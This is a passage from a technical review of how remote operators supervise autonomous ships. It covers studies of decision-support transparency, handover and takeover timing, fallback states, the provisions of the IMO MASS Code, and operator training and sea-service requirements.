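Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, started instead with almost no explanation. They asked seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea, to each imagine being in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a ship raised a red flag, the student went to a full bridge simulator and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre.

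An electronic chart showed a suggested route, which the ship would follow unless the student intervened. The students believed software had produced the route, but an experienced navigator had drawn it. In four of the eight scenarios the route was deliberately worse than it could have been, though it never led to a collision.

Afterwards the students marked their opinions on scales from 0 to 100%:

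| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Importance of understanding the system's reasoning | 87% |
| Overall experience of working with the system | 74% |
| Ease of understanding how it arrived at a suggestion | 59% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% |
| Understanding of how it builds its situational awareness | 40% |

When there was only one other ship, the students could usually work out the reason for the planned route from the traffic and the regulations. Five of the seven found this much harder when the system had to account for more than one ship. In the case most of them mentioned, two ships approached from starboard. The students thought the route turned to port and passed ahead of both, but it actually passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. They had misread the plan itself, so they needed to see the route correctly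 before an explanation of the reasons for it could help.

All seven trainees asked for a function to run the situation forward and see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which collision rules the system had applied, and three wanted to know which ships it had taken into account. The trainees made these requests after a short trial, and stated preferences don't establish what improves performance. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, the students' trust ratings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the aid (r = 0.45).

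The follow-up, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), tested some of these ideas by giving students and licensed navigators layers of labels, diagrams and simulations that showed different aspects of the system's work. The participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Seeing clearly how a plan will unfold can make it easier for navigators to accept the plan without checking the track it starts from.

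### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

When navigators ask why the ship is turning to starboard, they often mean why it isn't doing something else. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display around that kind of question. Their software compares many possible changes of course and speed. For each, it adds up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departure from the planned course, and it proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain why it prefers manoeuvre A to manoeuvre B, it calculates for each cost:

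advantage of A = cost of B − cost of A

It then reports only the largest advantage, in terms a navigator would use, such as a distance or a rule number.

In the crossing encounter above, compared with holding the present course, the turn to 040° increases the closest distance from zero to 1.4 miles. A turn of the same size to port would also give 1.4 miles, so distance can't explain why starboard is better. If the operator chose the port turn for comparison, the display would probably cite COLREG Rule 15, under which the give-way vessel should avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. Operators who can choose the alternative can therefore see a reason that the standard display would not show.

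Four experienced mariners tried the display in four recorded encounters, which they could pause and rewind. They generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. In a simple encounter, one mariner paid little attention to the explanations because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved, although the group's ratings pointed to a higher workload. Jose and colleagues suggest providing the explanations on request.

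In the encounter with two vessels approaching head-on, three of the four rejected the proposal. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the regulations. The software could not negotiate with another crew, so its explanation could not address the option those three preferred.

The formula is also biased, because it reports an advantage of the proposed manoeuvre but never one of the alternative. If the alternative were slightly riskier but far shorter, the operator would read only about the risk. Someone deciding whether to reject a proposal needs to know the advantages of both. The trial assumed that the software knew the other vessels' positions perfectly. It also had no group that worked without the explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

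### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What the display added | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) | 34 navigators | Plans, reasons and inputs | Interpret the system's behaviour | Better awareness, slower comprehension |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 56 psychology students | One confidence figure | Follow or reject advice within seconds | No benefit |
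| Madsen and colleagues (2023) | 7 deck officer students | A suggested route | Resolve the situation with at least a minute to act | Adequate with one ship, confusing with two |
| Jose and colleagues | 4 experienced mariners | Comparison with alternatives | Accept or decline, with pauses allowed | Rated useful, mainly in complex traffic |

The most important difference is probably the type of information. A navigator can check a planned track, and the vessels that led to it, against the traffic. A confidence figure indicates that the advice may be wrong but not where, so a navigator who doubts the advice has nothing specific to check.

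Experience matters too, because a navigator can tell from the code for a crossing which ship should give way, while a psychology student has only a few minutes' instruction to draw on. The tasks also measured different abilities. People can understand a system better and still follow its bad advice, and none of the four studies measured both outcomes in the same group of navigators. Time pressure would tend to reduce the value of the longer explanations, but none of the studies tested the same people on the same display with different amounts of time.

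### The view from the ship

Operators need a view of the water as well as displays of the software's reasoning. *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024), by researchers at SINTEF and UiT The Arctic University of Norway, includes a simulated case of remote navigation. It found that limited situational awareness may keep operators from making the best decisions in complex waters, and concluded that the onshore centre should do more to support that awareness.

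The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a case in UiT's bridge simulator, possibly the same one. An operator first had only radar information on the other vessels, then radar plus a camera that showed part of the view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before making a sharp turn, which the review describes as the safer choice. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The case illustrates how the same encounter can lead to different decisions on different displays, though a single operator's account can't establish how much a camera helps.

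The Norwegian University of Science and Technology has gone furthest towards recreating the bridge. *Situation awareness by design*, from the industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes how the university's researchers developed the Prometheus workstation over seven design cycles, from one screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. They tested it with the small ferry *milliAmpere1*. The cluster reports substantially better awareness and a lower mental load but gives no figures. An operator using the workstation directly controls one vessel at a time, and a panorama for each of six ships would bring back the problem of selection.

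### Tested designs and proposals

Guidance on designing these displays is much more common than tests of that guidance. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares's review of 100 studies repeats one study's criticism that most advice on trust and transparency is "unvalidated guidance".

| Recommendation | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Show the plan, then the reasons and inputs in layers | Controlled experiment with 34 navigators; benefit for awareness, cost in time |
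| Put a confidence figure beside the advice | Controlled experiment with 56 students; no benefit |
| Let the operator run the situation forward | All seven students asked for it; participants in the 2025 simulator study preferred projection layers |
| Compare the plan with an alternative | Favourable opinions from four mariners; no comparison group |
| Colour vessels by risk, from their closest distance and the time left | Design proposal in the review |
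| Adjust explanations to the situation and the operator's workload | Design proposal in the review |

The last and most ambitious proposal is software that estimates the operator's state from signs such as slow responses and earlier interventions. It would combine this estimate with the traffic, the weather and the quality of the data link to decide whether to show an overview, a reason, a measure of uncertainty, an alternative or an explanation for an emergency. This could spare a busy operator from reading a page of text, but it would also add another filter, and the operator couldn't see what it left out. If the software misjudged the risk, it might omit the detail that would have revealed its mistake. A safer version would let the operator open any of these layers at any time and keep each one in a fixed place on the screen.

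In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams for the operation of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch (2025) studied design through interviews about operators' decisions and a systematic search for errors that a control centre's design might cause. Her four groups of design and training principles cover developing correct expectations of the automation, supporting the supervisory role, helping operators process digital information, and handling faults and recovering the ship. Lynch presents her methods as a way to generate concepts before the systems or their users exist. This makes them useful early in a project, but the finished display still needs trials with operators.

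### Meeting the MASS Code's provisions

Operators are expected to understand the system's output (II/8.7.1), so they need to see the planned manoeuvre and the reasons for it. They also need an independent source of information to verify the system's decisions, because the reasons may be based on a faulty track.

Under III/18.2.4, remote operators should know the status of the connection, which belongs next to the data it affects. An operator studying a camera image that is 20 seconds old can easily overlook a green symbol in the corner of the screen. Printing the image's age on the image puts the warning where the operator is already looking.

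The words "as necessary" in chapter 16 allow designers to hide some information until the operator clicks to see it. The experiments support doing this for long explanations. The planned track, the time left to act and the vessels the software has taken into account should stay visible, because without them an operator cannot tell which explanation to open.

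## Taking control in time

An operator can see clearly on a display that a plan is bad and still have too little time to change it. How much time remains depends partly on who notices the problem. In a handover, the automation detects a critical event and passes control to a person, while in a takeover, a person detects the event and takes control.

Research on cars uses these terms differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of that research, measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, so the same event on a ship would count as a handover. The first input shows that the driver has reacted, but not that they understand the road ahead. In a car, the time budget runs from the request until the automation disengages. If a ship's software keeps control until someone takes it, as Porathe recommends, the budget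 ends at the last moment when a manoeuvre can still get the ship clear.

### From the first sign to the manoeuvre

1. Notice the problem. The first sign may be an alert, a departure from the plan or a radio call from another vessel.
2. Identify the ship and its mode. The operator confirms which ship it is, which functions are autonomous at that moment and who has control. Under III/18.2.4, remote operators should know which systems they can control and from where someone is exercising control.
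3. Rebuild awareness, starting with the time left. Then come the danger itself, what the software is about to do, and the room to manoeuvre.
4. Decide whether to let the software's plan run, choose an alternative or take control.
5. Override the automation, and tell colleagues.
6. Confirm the effect on the ship. A light on the console shows that the workstation sent the order, while a change in rudder angle and then in heading shows that the ship is obeying it.
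7. Hand control back once the ship is clear. The operator first checks what the software will do next, because it may turn straight back towards the old route and the vessel that the ship has just avoided. The criteria and procedures for changing mode belong in the ship's operating documents (II/8.6.1).

*Foundation models on the bridge* describes five runs with a small boat in a harbour, supervised from a remote operations centre. A researcher triggered an alert about a diver's flag, and software that interprets camera images chose a cautious path. The operator then took over by joystick and brought the boat to the dock. The operators needed the screen to always show explicitly which mode the boat was in and who had control. They also struggled to divide their attention between the map and the camera, and wanted the hazard marked in the camera image with the time the system last detected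 it. These findings can suggest what to put on a screen, but five runs of one scenario are too few to measure how much faster or safer such a display would make a handover.

If control moves between workstations, III/18.2.5 adds conditions. The stations should be able to transfer and synchronise all necessary information, the ship should not lose control during the transfer, and both the centre and the ship should clearly indicate who has control.

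### When the machine gives no warning

In a handover, the alert identifies the ship and usually the problem, and the software may already be carrying out a plan. If the software fails without detecting the failure, the operator gets none of this help. The first sign has to come from a scan, a scheduled check or someone outside the centre. The operator then has to diagnose the problem on a display that may still show everything as normal, while the ship continues on the faulty plan.

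An automatic fallback may not help either, because the same undetected failure can keep it from starting. The operator also has to be confident enough to contradict a system that reports no fault, and automation bias makes this harder.

### Gamers and navigators in a simulator

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested both kinds of transfer with 32 participants. Each participant monitored passively, then dealt with a handover and afterwards a takeover. The researchers varied five factors:

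| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Gamers or navigators | Both groups had skills that transferred to the task; neither did better overall |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

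(What the first result means for recruitment is a matter for the section on skills and training.)

The results for ships, time and decision support are all in the direction a designer would expect. To plan a watch, a company also needs to know the size of the effects, such as how many more interventions fail or how many seconds of delay a third ship adds. The experiment compared one ship with three, so it doesn't show where between them performance begins to decline, or how much worse it would be with six.

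The size of the experiment limits what it can show about combinations of factors. Five factors with two conditions each give 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If each combination had one participant, every row of the table compares 16 people with 16 others. The hardest case for a control room, with three ships, 20 seconds and no decision support, would have been tested on only four people.

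The small effect of monitoring time does not show that a long watch is harmless, because thirty minutes is a small part of a working shift and people who come to a simulator for an experiment probably expect something to happen. The handover also always came first, so participants had some practice by the time of the takeover. Comparing the two directly could therefore understate how much harder an unannounced event is.

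Both time limits in the experiment were short. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), who concluded that a takeover can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Someone with only 20 seconds may therefore have no time left for the manoeuvre. Sixty seconds is the shortest time Porathe would give a person, so the experiment is most informative about emergencies that a good design would try to keep away from the operator.

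### How long a master needs

Conventional ships have long had a kind of handover, in which the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge. Until then, the ship runs without the master's involvement. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this similarity to autonomous ships to estimate how long a person needs to take over. They surveyed 47 master mariners, and 38 reported emergency calls, averaging about 11 each over their careers.

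| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach the bridge and build awareness | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time budget | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Difference | 7.1 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Officer's handover fully effective | 32 of 37 | 27 of 37 |
| Bridge alarms no help | 9 cases | 11 of 37 |

The masters took about as long to respond in both cases, although they had less time in the stressful one. The researchers presume that masters hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and judge the urgency when they arrive. More experienced masters did not respond faster (r = −0.007).

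A watch plan based on the average response time would give slower people too little time. Nine of the 47 masters estimated their emergency response time at five minutes, and the longest estimates were ten minutes, which is more than the average time budget in the most stressful cases.

The masters most often named collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call, even though they must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had called them too late. The captain in the MUNIN trials had the same problem when the operator delayed asking for help. Some masters named fire as their most stressful case, but none had mentioned it when listing the usual reasons for a call. A designer who asks seafarers only about routine calls could therefore leave fire out of the events that trigger a handover.

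The figures come from memory, and the researchers accept that 47 masters are not a representative sample. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console doesn't have to make. But the master knows the ship, can look outside on arrival and can question the officer. An operator ashore may have only the machine's account, and the masters rated alarms well below a colleague's briefing. So three minutes is a reasonable starting assumption for a remote operator, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

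### Porathe's display for getting into the loop

An operator who responds to an alert needs the kind of briefing that an officer gives the master. Porathe has sketched a screen for this, called the Quickly Getting into the Loop Display. It always has the same layout, so operators can learn in training where to look.

In his example, a vessel approaches from port and should give way, but has shown no sign of doing so. Under COLREG Rule 17, own ship keeps its course and speed, but may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. The screen shows:

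- a border in yellow for information, orange for a warning or red for an alarm;
- an icon for the kind of problem, here a ship drawn with the type, size and angle that someone on the bridge would see;
- a countdown, as a number and a shrinking disc, to the moment when the software will act;
- a symbol for wind, current, daylight and visibility, which also shows whether the rule for restricted visibility applies;
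- a short text with the problem, the relevant rule and the planned action, and a button to carry out the action at once;
- a chart or camera view.

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) adds alternatives that the operator can select with a click. On the *Viking Sky*, one alternative could have been to delay the engine shutdown while the screen continued to show oil pressure and cylinder temperatures. Operators could also correct the software's assumptions, for example by clicking on the route another ship will take after it announces its intentions by radio.

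He doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. They would normally set a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route. For emergencies he proposes a joystick with a button on top that suspends the automation. Twisting the stick changes the heading, and tilting it moves the ship ahead, astern or sideways.

According to Porathe, whether the response time for a handover should be "six seconds or six minutes" depends on the situation and on how involved the operator already is. He proposes "operator readiness levels". During a shift, an operator would supervise one ship in difficult waters at some times and several on the open sea at others, and each period would have its own maximum response time. The software would adapt to the current level. It would need to call an operator at a low level of readiness earlier, which is possible only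 if it can predict the problem that far ahead.

Neither paper reports a test. The first presents an early prototype and leaves testing to future studies, and the second is a concept paper. The design is plausible, but neither paper measures how quickly it helps anyone understand the situation well enough to take control. Like any call from the software, it also depends on the software recognising the problem correctly.

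The example also leaves little time, with 36 seconds remaining before the ship turns. That may be enough to recognise an obviously bad plan, but it is less than the one minute that Porathe himself treats as the lower limit for a human decision.

### A time budget

A company can test its own arrangements by adding up the time each step takes. In an example with assumed figures, the alert comes 12 minutes before the closest point of approach and the turn must start 5 minutes before it, which leaves 7 minutes for all the steps.

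| Step | Duration | Time left before the turn must start |
|---|---|---|
| Alert leaves the ship | – | 7 min 00 s |
| Link delay | 10 s | 6 min 50 s |
| Reading the alert | 60 s | 5 min 50 s |
| Rebuilding awareness | 120 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Deciding | 60 s | 2 min 50 s |

The margin of 2 minutes 50 seconds looks comfortable until another ship calls. If that call takes 3 minutes, the turn starts 10 seconds late. The calculation even assumes that the operator can return to the first ship without having to refresh any of the picture. (How often calls overlap depends on staffing, which the section on dividing the watch covers.)

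A 10-second delay does not cause a collision by itself. In the earlier crossing example, with both ships at 12 knots, a turn to 040° started 5 minutes before the collision would keep the ships about 900 metres apart at their closest. Each further minute of waiting reduces that distance by about 180 metres, so 10 seconds reduces it by about 30 metres. But the margin for absorbing errors has gone, so any further delay from a slow link or a misread screen brings the ships closer together.

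The margin also depends on who is on watch. Reading and rebuilding awareness together take 3 minutes in the example, close to the masters' average. An operator who needs 5 minutes for both has 50 seconds left, and one who needs 10 starts the turn more than 4 minutes late.

If no alert comes, the operator has to notice the danger within the first 2 minutes 50 seconds, assuming the remaining steps take as long as before. Suppose the operator relies only on MUNIN's scheduled visits of 10 minutes per ship every hour. The chance that a visit overlaps with that period is:

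(10 + 2.83) / 60 ≈ 0.21

In about four cases out of five, the operator would not be looking at the ship in time. In the remaining cases, the operator would still have to spot the error.

Issuing the alert 15 minutes ahead instead of 12 would allow time for the 3-minute call, but the predictions would be less certain and there would be more false alerts. Passing the second call to a colleague avoids both problems, provided that someone is free.

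### When time runs out

Three options remain when the operator can't complete all the steps.

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | A working link and a person who understands enough of the situation | The order comes too late, or the person makes a hasty mistake |
| Automatic avoidance | Correct tracks, room to manoeuvre and a situation within the software's limits | The software acts on a faulty account or misjudges what the other crew will do |
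| Fallback state | Detection that the ship has left its operating limits, and a state that suits the place | The predefined response makes the situation worse, or never starts |

If the ship has a sound plan at handover, automatic avoidance is usually the best choice. An operator with a minute left can just check whether the plan is clearly wrong and let it run if it isn't. Taking control halfway through a turn can be more dangerous than letting a mediocre plan run, because the other ship's crew has already seen the turn and may be responding to it.

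However, a human override is better if the operator has evidence that the machine's picture is wrong, such as a vessel visible on camera that the system is not tracking, because automatic avoidance would work from the same error. The operator's own picture can be incomplete, as long as it covers the immediate danger and the water the ship will enter when it turns.

A fallback state makes most sense when the ship can no longer operate within its limits, whether or not an operator is available. Loss of the data link may be such a case, and it also rules out a human override from shore. In the *Foundation models on the bridge* trial, which used a variant, the software chose a short, cautious movement to gain time until the operator took over. The choice took about 30 seconds, during which a ship at 12 knots would cover 185 metres. The researchers recommend a model that answers in under 10 seconds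 and keeps re-evaluating the scene.

### Why stopping may be unsafe

Stopping is a difficult fallback state for a ship, which has no brakes. The international manoeuvring standard allows a ship up to 15 of its own lengths for an emergency stop, or 3 kilometres for a ship 200 metres long. As the ship slows, its rudder becomes less effective. Once stopped, it drifts with wind and current unless it can anchor or hold its position with thrusters. After the *Viking Sky* lost its engines, its crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting. According to Porathe, it was about a ship's length from grounding when the crew restarted the generators after half an hour.

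Stopping can also cause a collision. Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another vessel 3 nautical miles to the west and 2 to the north is heading east at 12 knots. If both continue, own ship crosses ahead, and the closest distance between them is about 0.7 miles. If own ship instead shuts down its engines and stops 2 miles north of its starting position, it lies in the other vessel's path. The other vessel reaches that point after 15 minutes. Its crew can still turn, but they have to recognise that a ship they expected to pass ahead has stopped.

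There is some evidence on how often people would accept staying put. For *Foundation models on the bridge*, people judged possible manoeuvres in 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire or a diver's flag:

| Response | Acceptable | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 45% | 38% |
| Keep to starboard | 50% | 13% |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the image-interpreting software | 68% | 48% |

Staying in place was thus often the best response, but it was still unacceptable in more than half the scenes. The software's advantage is less certain, because with only 40 scenes the statistical ranges for 45% and 68% overlap. In simulated runs of the ten fire scenes, its choice increased the distance from the fire by only 3.5 metres on average after a minute at one knot. The scenes also came from a single harbour and a small boat that can hold its position. Stopping safely would be harder for a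 large ship in a busy channel.

### Fallback and override under the MASS Code

Paragraph II/8.4 does not prescribe stopping or any other particular fallback state. IMO sets conditions that every state should meet:

- A ship that deviates from its operational envelope should enter a predefined fallback state. A fault in a single system need not trigger this if the ship as a whole can stay within the envelope (II/8.3.3).
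- The conditions and actions for entering and leaving the state should also be predefined, and it should be possible to test them.
- The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. A risk assessment should show that the state prevents further deterioration, and being in it should not result in an intolerable risk.
- Depending on that assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time during normal operation.
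- The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state and while it remains there.

A company that planned to stop the ship in every emergency would struggle to meet the third condition in a traffic lane. It might need different fallback states for open water, channels and berths. If the ship deviates beyond any predefined fallback state, contingency plans should take over (II/8.5). Similarly, automatic avoidance action should not lead to another situation with intolerable risk (III/16.4.3).

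The human option requires both the "ample" time and "sufficient" information of II/8.7.4 and the simple, independent and immediate override of III/16.5. A joystick can meet III/16.5 without meeting II/8.7.4, because its button instantly transfers control to someone who may need three minutes to understand the situation. An administration can check both by asking for a time budget with measured durations, including those for the slowest operators and for a call from a second ship.

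The override should work from any location where someone can control navigation, but III/18.2.5 rules out control from two locations at once. On a plain reading, a colleague who spots the danger from another workstation can't take over immediately. The colleague has to alert the operator in control or wait for the centre to transfer control, and the time budget should include that delay.

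## Skills and training for the supervising role

A time budget for taking control is realistic only if the operator can read the alert, find the danger and choose a manoeuvre in the minutes available. Examiners need an observable sign of each skill, because operators' accounts of themselves are unreliable. Most students in the exercise near Land's End said they had little trust in their navigation systems, yet they were slow to notice a false position.

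| Skill | Why the operator needs it | Observable sign of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and collision rules | To judge whether the software's plan is legal and safe | With the software's suggestion hidden, states which vessel gives way and where there is room to turn |
| Limits of each sensor | To know what the traffic picture may lack | When fog comes down, names the objects that could now be missing and opens the sensor most likely to show them |
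| Judging uncertainty | To decide whether a check is worth the wait | States which result would change the plan, sets a deadline and acts at the deadline even without a result |
| Dividing attention | To keep every ship under supervision | Finishes the scan of all ships while one has a problem, or hands the others to a colleague |
| Diagnosing faults | To correct the right part of the account | Traces a discrepancy to a sensor, the link or the software, and names a check that could disprove the diagnosis |
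| Taking over | To get the ship clear in time | States the ship's mode before touching the controls, then confirms the change of heading |
| Communicating | To get help and agree manoeuvres | Gives a colleague the ship, the danger and the time left, and has them repeat it; identifies other vessels to their crews or traffic services by position as well as name |

A deck officer's training covers the rules and much of the radio work, but it doesn't guarantee the other skills the supervising role requires. In Chan's simulator studies, seafarers had trouble diagnosing faults in the automation.

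### How crews keep their ship-handling skills

Ferries with automatic steering offer an early view of how supervision affects skill. For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine designers and researchers, and five navigators on two Norwegian ferries. They also observed the work on one ferry, which they call the *Korsvika*. It carries almost 600 passengers and 200 cars, and can cross and dock automatically. The other, the *Vikhammer*, can cross automatically but not dock automatically.

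The automation could not avoid other vessels, so when a small boat came too close, the navigator pressed a button marked "MANUAL" and steered around it. One navigator described the crew as "the backup if something happens".

On the *Korsvika*, 50 to 70% of crossings were automatic. The crew had started to steer by hand at least twice per shift. The shipowner wrote this practice into its procedures, and navigators returning from holiday may steer for a whole shift. One navigator said that after a lot of automatic sailing he needed a couple of manual trips to get the feel back. Nearly every crossing on the *Vikhammer* was automatic. One of its navigators had stopped steering by hand a year and a half earlier, although the crew might still steer manually to save time when carrying an ambulance.

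From these accounts, Veitch and colleagues infer that skill declines quickly, "possibly over the course of days", and that regular practice counters this effectively. But they did not measure anyone's ship-handling, and nobody tested whether the *Vikhammer*'s crew had become worse at it. Two manual trips per shift may reflect caution more than a decline within days. A proper measurement would compare how well the same navigators dock by hand after breaks of different lengths.

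Evidence from aviation supports the general direction of the effect. Investigators of the Air France crash listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among its contributing causes, and the airlines' association IATA now recommends regular manual flying.

Operators ashore can't rely on ordinary work for this practice. At the call rate assumed earlier, an operator with six ships answers about 14 calls in a 12-hour shift. If one call in 50 requires steering by hand, the operator steers about once every three or four shifts, while the *Korsvika*'s navigators would steer at least seven times in the same number of shifts. A centre therefore has to schedule practice, either in a simulator or on a real ship in open water. Operators should use the controls they would have in an emergency, with the usual delay on the link. They also need separate practice in diagnosing faults, since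 steering a ship with no faults doesn't maintain that skill.

### Training people as a team

An operator who diagnoses a fault correctly can still fail to pass the information on. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reviews 51 publications on how teams build and share an understanding of their situation. Most of the evidence probably comes from other industries, though the review gives no exact share. Only 19 publications fall under its maritime theme, and even that theme includes simulated submarine control rooms and draws on railway control and emergency management. Much of the rest concerns nuclear power stations, aviation and general psychology. Josten included these fields because research on remote maritime operations is limited.

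Some findings from studies related to remotely piloted aircraft plausibly carry over to autonomous ships. In these studies, teams that included a software agent coordinated their awareness of unexpected events less well than all-human teams. Josten attributes this partly to the software's failure to anticipate what its teammates needed. Operators should therefore learn to request information from the system before they need it.

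In a simulated submarine control room, the crew talked less but completed more tasks when seated in an inward-facing circle. A trainer who scored crews on how often they talked would have rated this better arrangement lower. Josten likewise does not accept frequent communication alone as evidence of shared understanding, because the information must also be relevant and a colleague must use it.

In Josten's reading of the 2018 collision between the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* and the tanker *Sola TS*, the frigate's bridge team and the vessel traffic service, the shore station that monitors shipping in the area, had conflicting pictures of the traffic and did not reconcile them. A remote operator could have the same problem with people outside the control room, such as a traffic service, a pilot or another ship's crew.

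The review recommends that training include debriefings on teamwork and explicit rules for when to engage or disengage the automation. Operators should also practise recovering their awareness after long periods of automatic operation. They should learn to notice when they have become a bottleneck and ask for help before their performance drops. The operator who called the captain late in the MUNIN trials had no rule for when to ask for help.

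The advice is sensible, but Josten lists tests of team training in maritime operations with automation as future work. The review is also limited because one person did the screening and coding, and 16 of the 65 reports sought could not be obtained.

### Training and watchkeeping under the MASS Code

Chapter 14 of the MASS Code builds on STCW, the 1978 convention that sets minimum standards for seafarers' training, certificates and watches. Remote operators at any level of responsibility should have qualifications at least at the level STCW requires. Under II/14.4.2, IMO adds several provisions for their role:

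- Operators should demonstrate that they can perform the functions assigned to them.
- They should complete additional training in remote operations, including how the systems in the centre and on the ship work, and someone should evaluate what they have learned.
- When they are assigned to a ship, they should familiarise themselves with its equipment, procedures and characteristics, and with their routine and emergency duties.
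- Training and drills required for the ship should extend to the centre and its operators, as appropriate.

If the ship also has a crew, II/14.4.1 calls for crew and operators to train together for emergencies and system failures. Crew members need additional training in the ship's autonomous and remote systems.

Remote operators may keep a watch without being on board, and may share it with the crew if the lines of authority are clear (II/14.3). Before taking responsibility for a watch, they should have enough time to establish situational awareness and be "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre (II/14.2.2), so an operator with six different ships needs to be fully familiar with six sets of equipment and procedures. Giving each operator more ships to reduce staff costs will therefore increase a company's familiarisation costs.

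The chapter leaves several decisions to national administrations:

| Decision | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| Whether STCW's watchkeeping rules apply ashore | The administration may treat the centre as directly associated with the bridge or as part of the machinery space |
| Length, syllabus and pass mark of the additional training | No figures or detailed syllabus |
| Which tasks someone must do on board | Operators should not have tasks that they can't carry out safely from the centre, or that the administration reserves for people on board |
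| Whether work ashore counts when an operator renews a certificate | The administration may accept it as equivalent to sea service |

Officers certified under STCW must show every five years that they are still competent, usually with at least 12 months of sea service in that period. Remote operators would need another route, such as a test or a course, unless the administration counted remote work toward renewal. If it did, they could keep their certificates for decades without returning to sea. The chapter sets no minimum amount of manual practice for them, so the administration or the company has to set one.

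### Standards still in development

According to DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*, the IMO sub-committee responsible for training noted in February 2025 that detailed training requirements for autonomous ships would have to wait until the Code's technical requirements were final. It also agreed that STCW's existing rule on trials would apply to trials of these ships. The voluntary Code now has its technical text, but its training chapter remains general.

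IMO is also revising STCW as a whole, under a mandate dating from April 2022 (IMO, *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*). Its Secretary-General announced in February 2026 that the revision phase had begun (Dominguez, 2026, *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*). According to the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026), the working group intends to let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea service required for an officer's first certificate. More than 37 flag states supported the change. IMO has not adopted it, and it concerns officers on conventional ships, but it is relevant to how much sea time a remote operator should need.

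DNV's *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021), a private standard, is more detailed than the Code. It sets out a base set of competencies for monitoring and controlling autonomous, remotely operated and remotely supported vessels. These include handling emergencies, managing people and resources in the centre, working with automated systems, and communicating with others on the ship's behalf, according to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*. DNV developed the standard with Kongsberg Maritime, the shipping group Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority.

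A companion document describes how to examine and certify operators. DNV allows documented experience from other industries to replace at least one of the scheme's requirements, after evaluating each case. Additional notations in the standard cover particular areas of operation, so an employer should check that a certificate covers the work.

The 2021 edition is five years older than the MASS Code, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists it as inactive. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask DNV which edition applies and ask the administration whether it accepts the certificate. DNV also certifies training centres, simulators and examination centres under the scheme, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme's success.

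### The dispute over sea experience

On a plain reading, the MASS Code favours operators who have been to sea. A first certificate as a deck officer normally requires at least 12 months of sea service within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. But the Code refers to the "level" of qualification, which an administration might read as requiring equal competence rather than the same certificate.

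Supporters of a sea-service requirement point to knowledge that experienced officers use but cannot fully write down. In strong wind, one navigator on the ferry *Korsvika* took over from the automation and steered slightly north, then slightly south, across the waves. The automatic route was safe for the ferry, but he was concerned that passengers might fall as it rolled. He had received no alert to intervene. The designers Veitch and colleagues interviewed tended to describe decisions in terms of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, while the navigators relied on rules of thumb from experience. A training course based only on the designers' description could omit those rules.

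The law also assumes a seafarer's judgement, and the duties it imposes are no easier to meet when the person responsible is ashore. COLREG refers to the "ordinary practice of seamen", and the Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for masters and officers with appropriate qualifications in seamanship.

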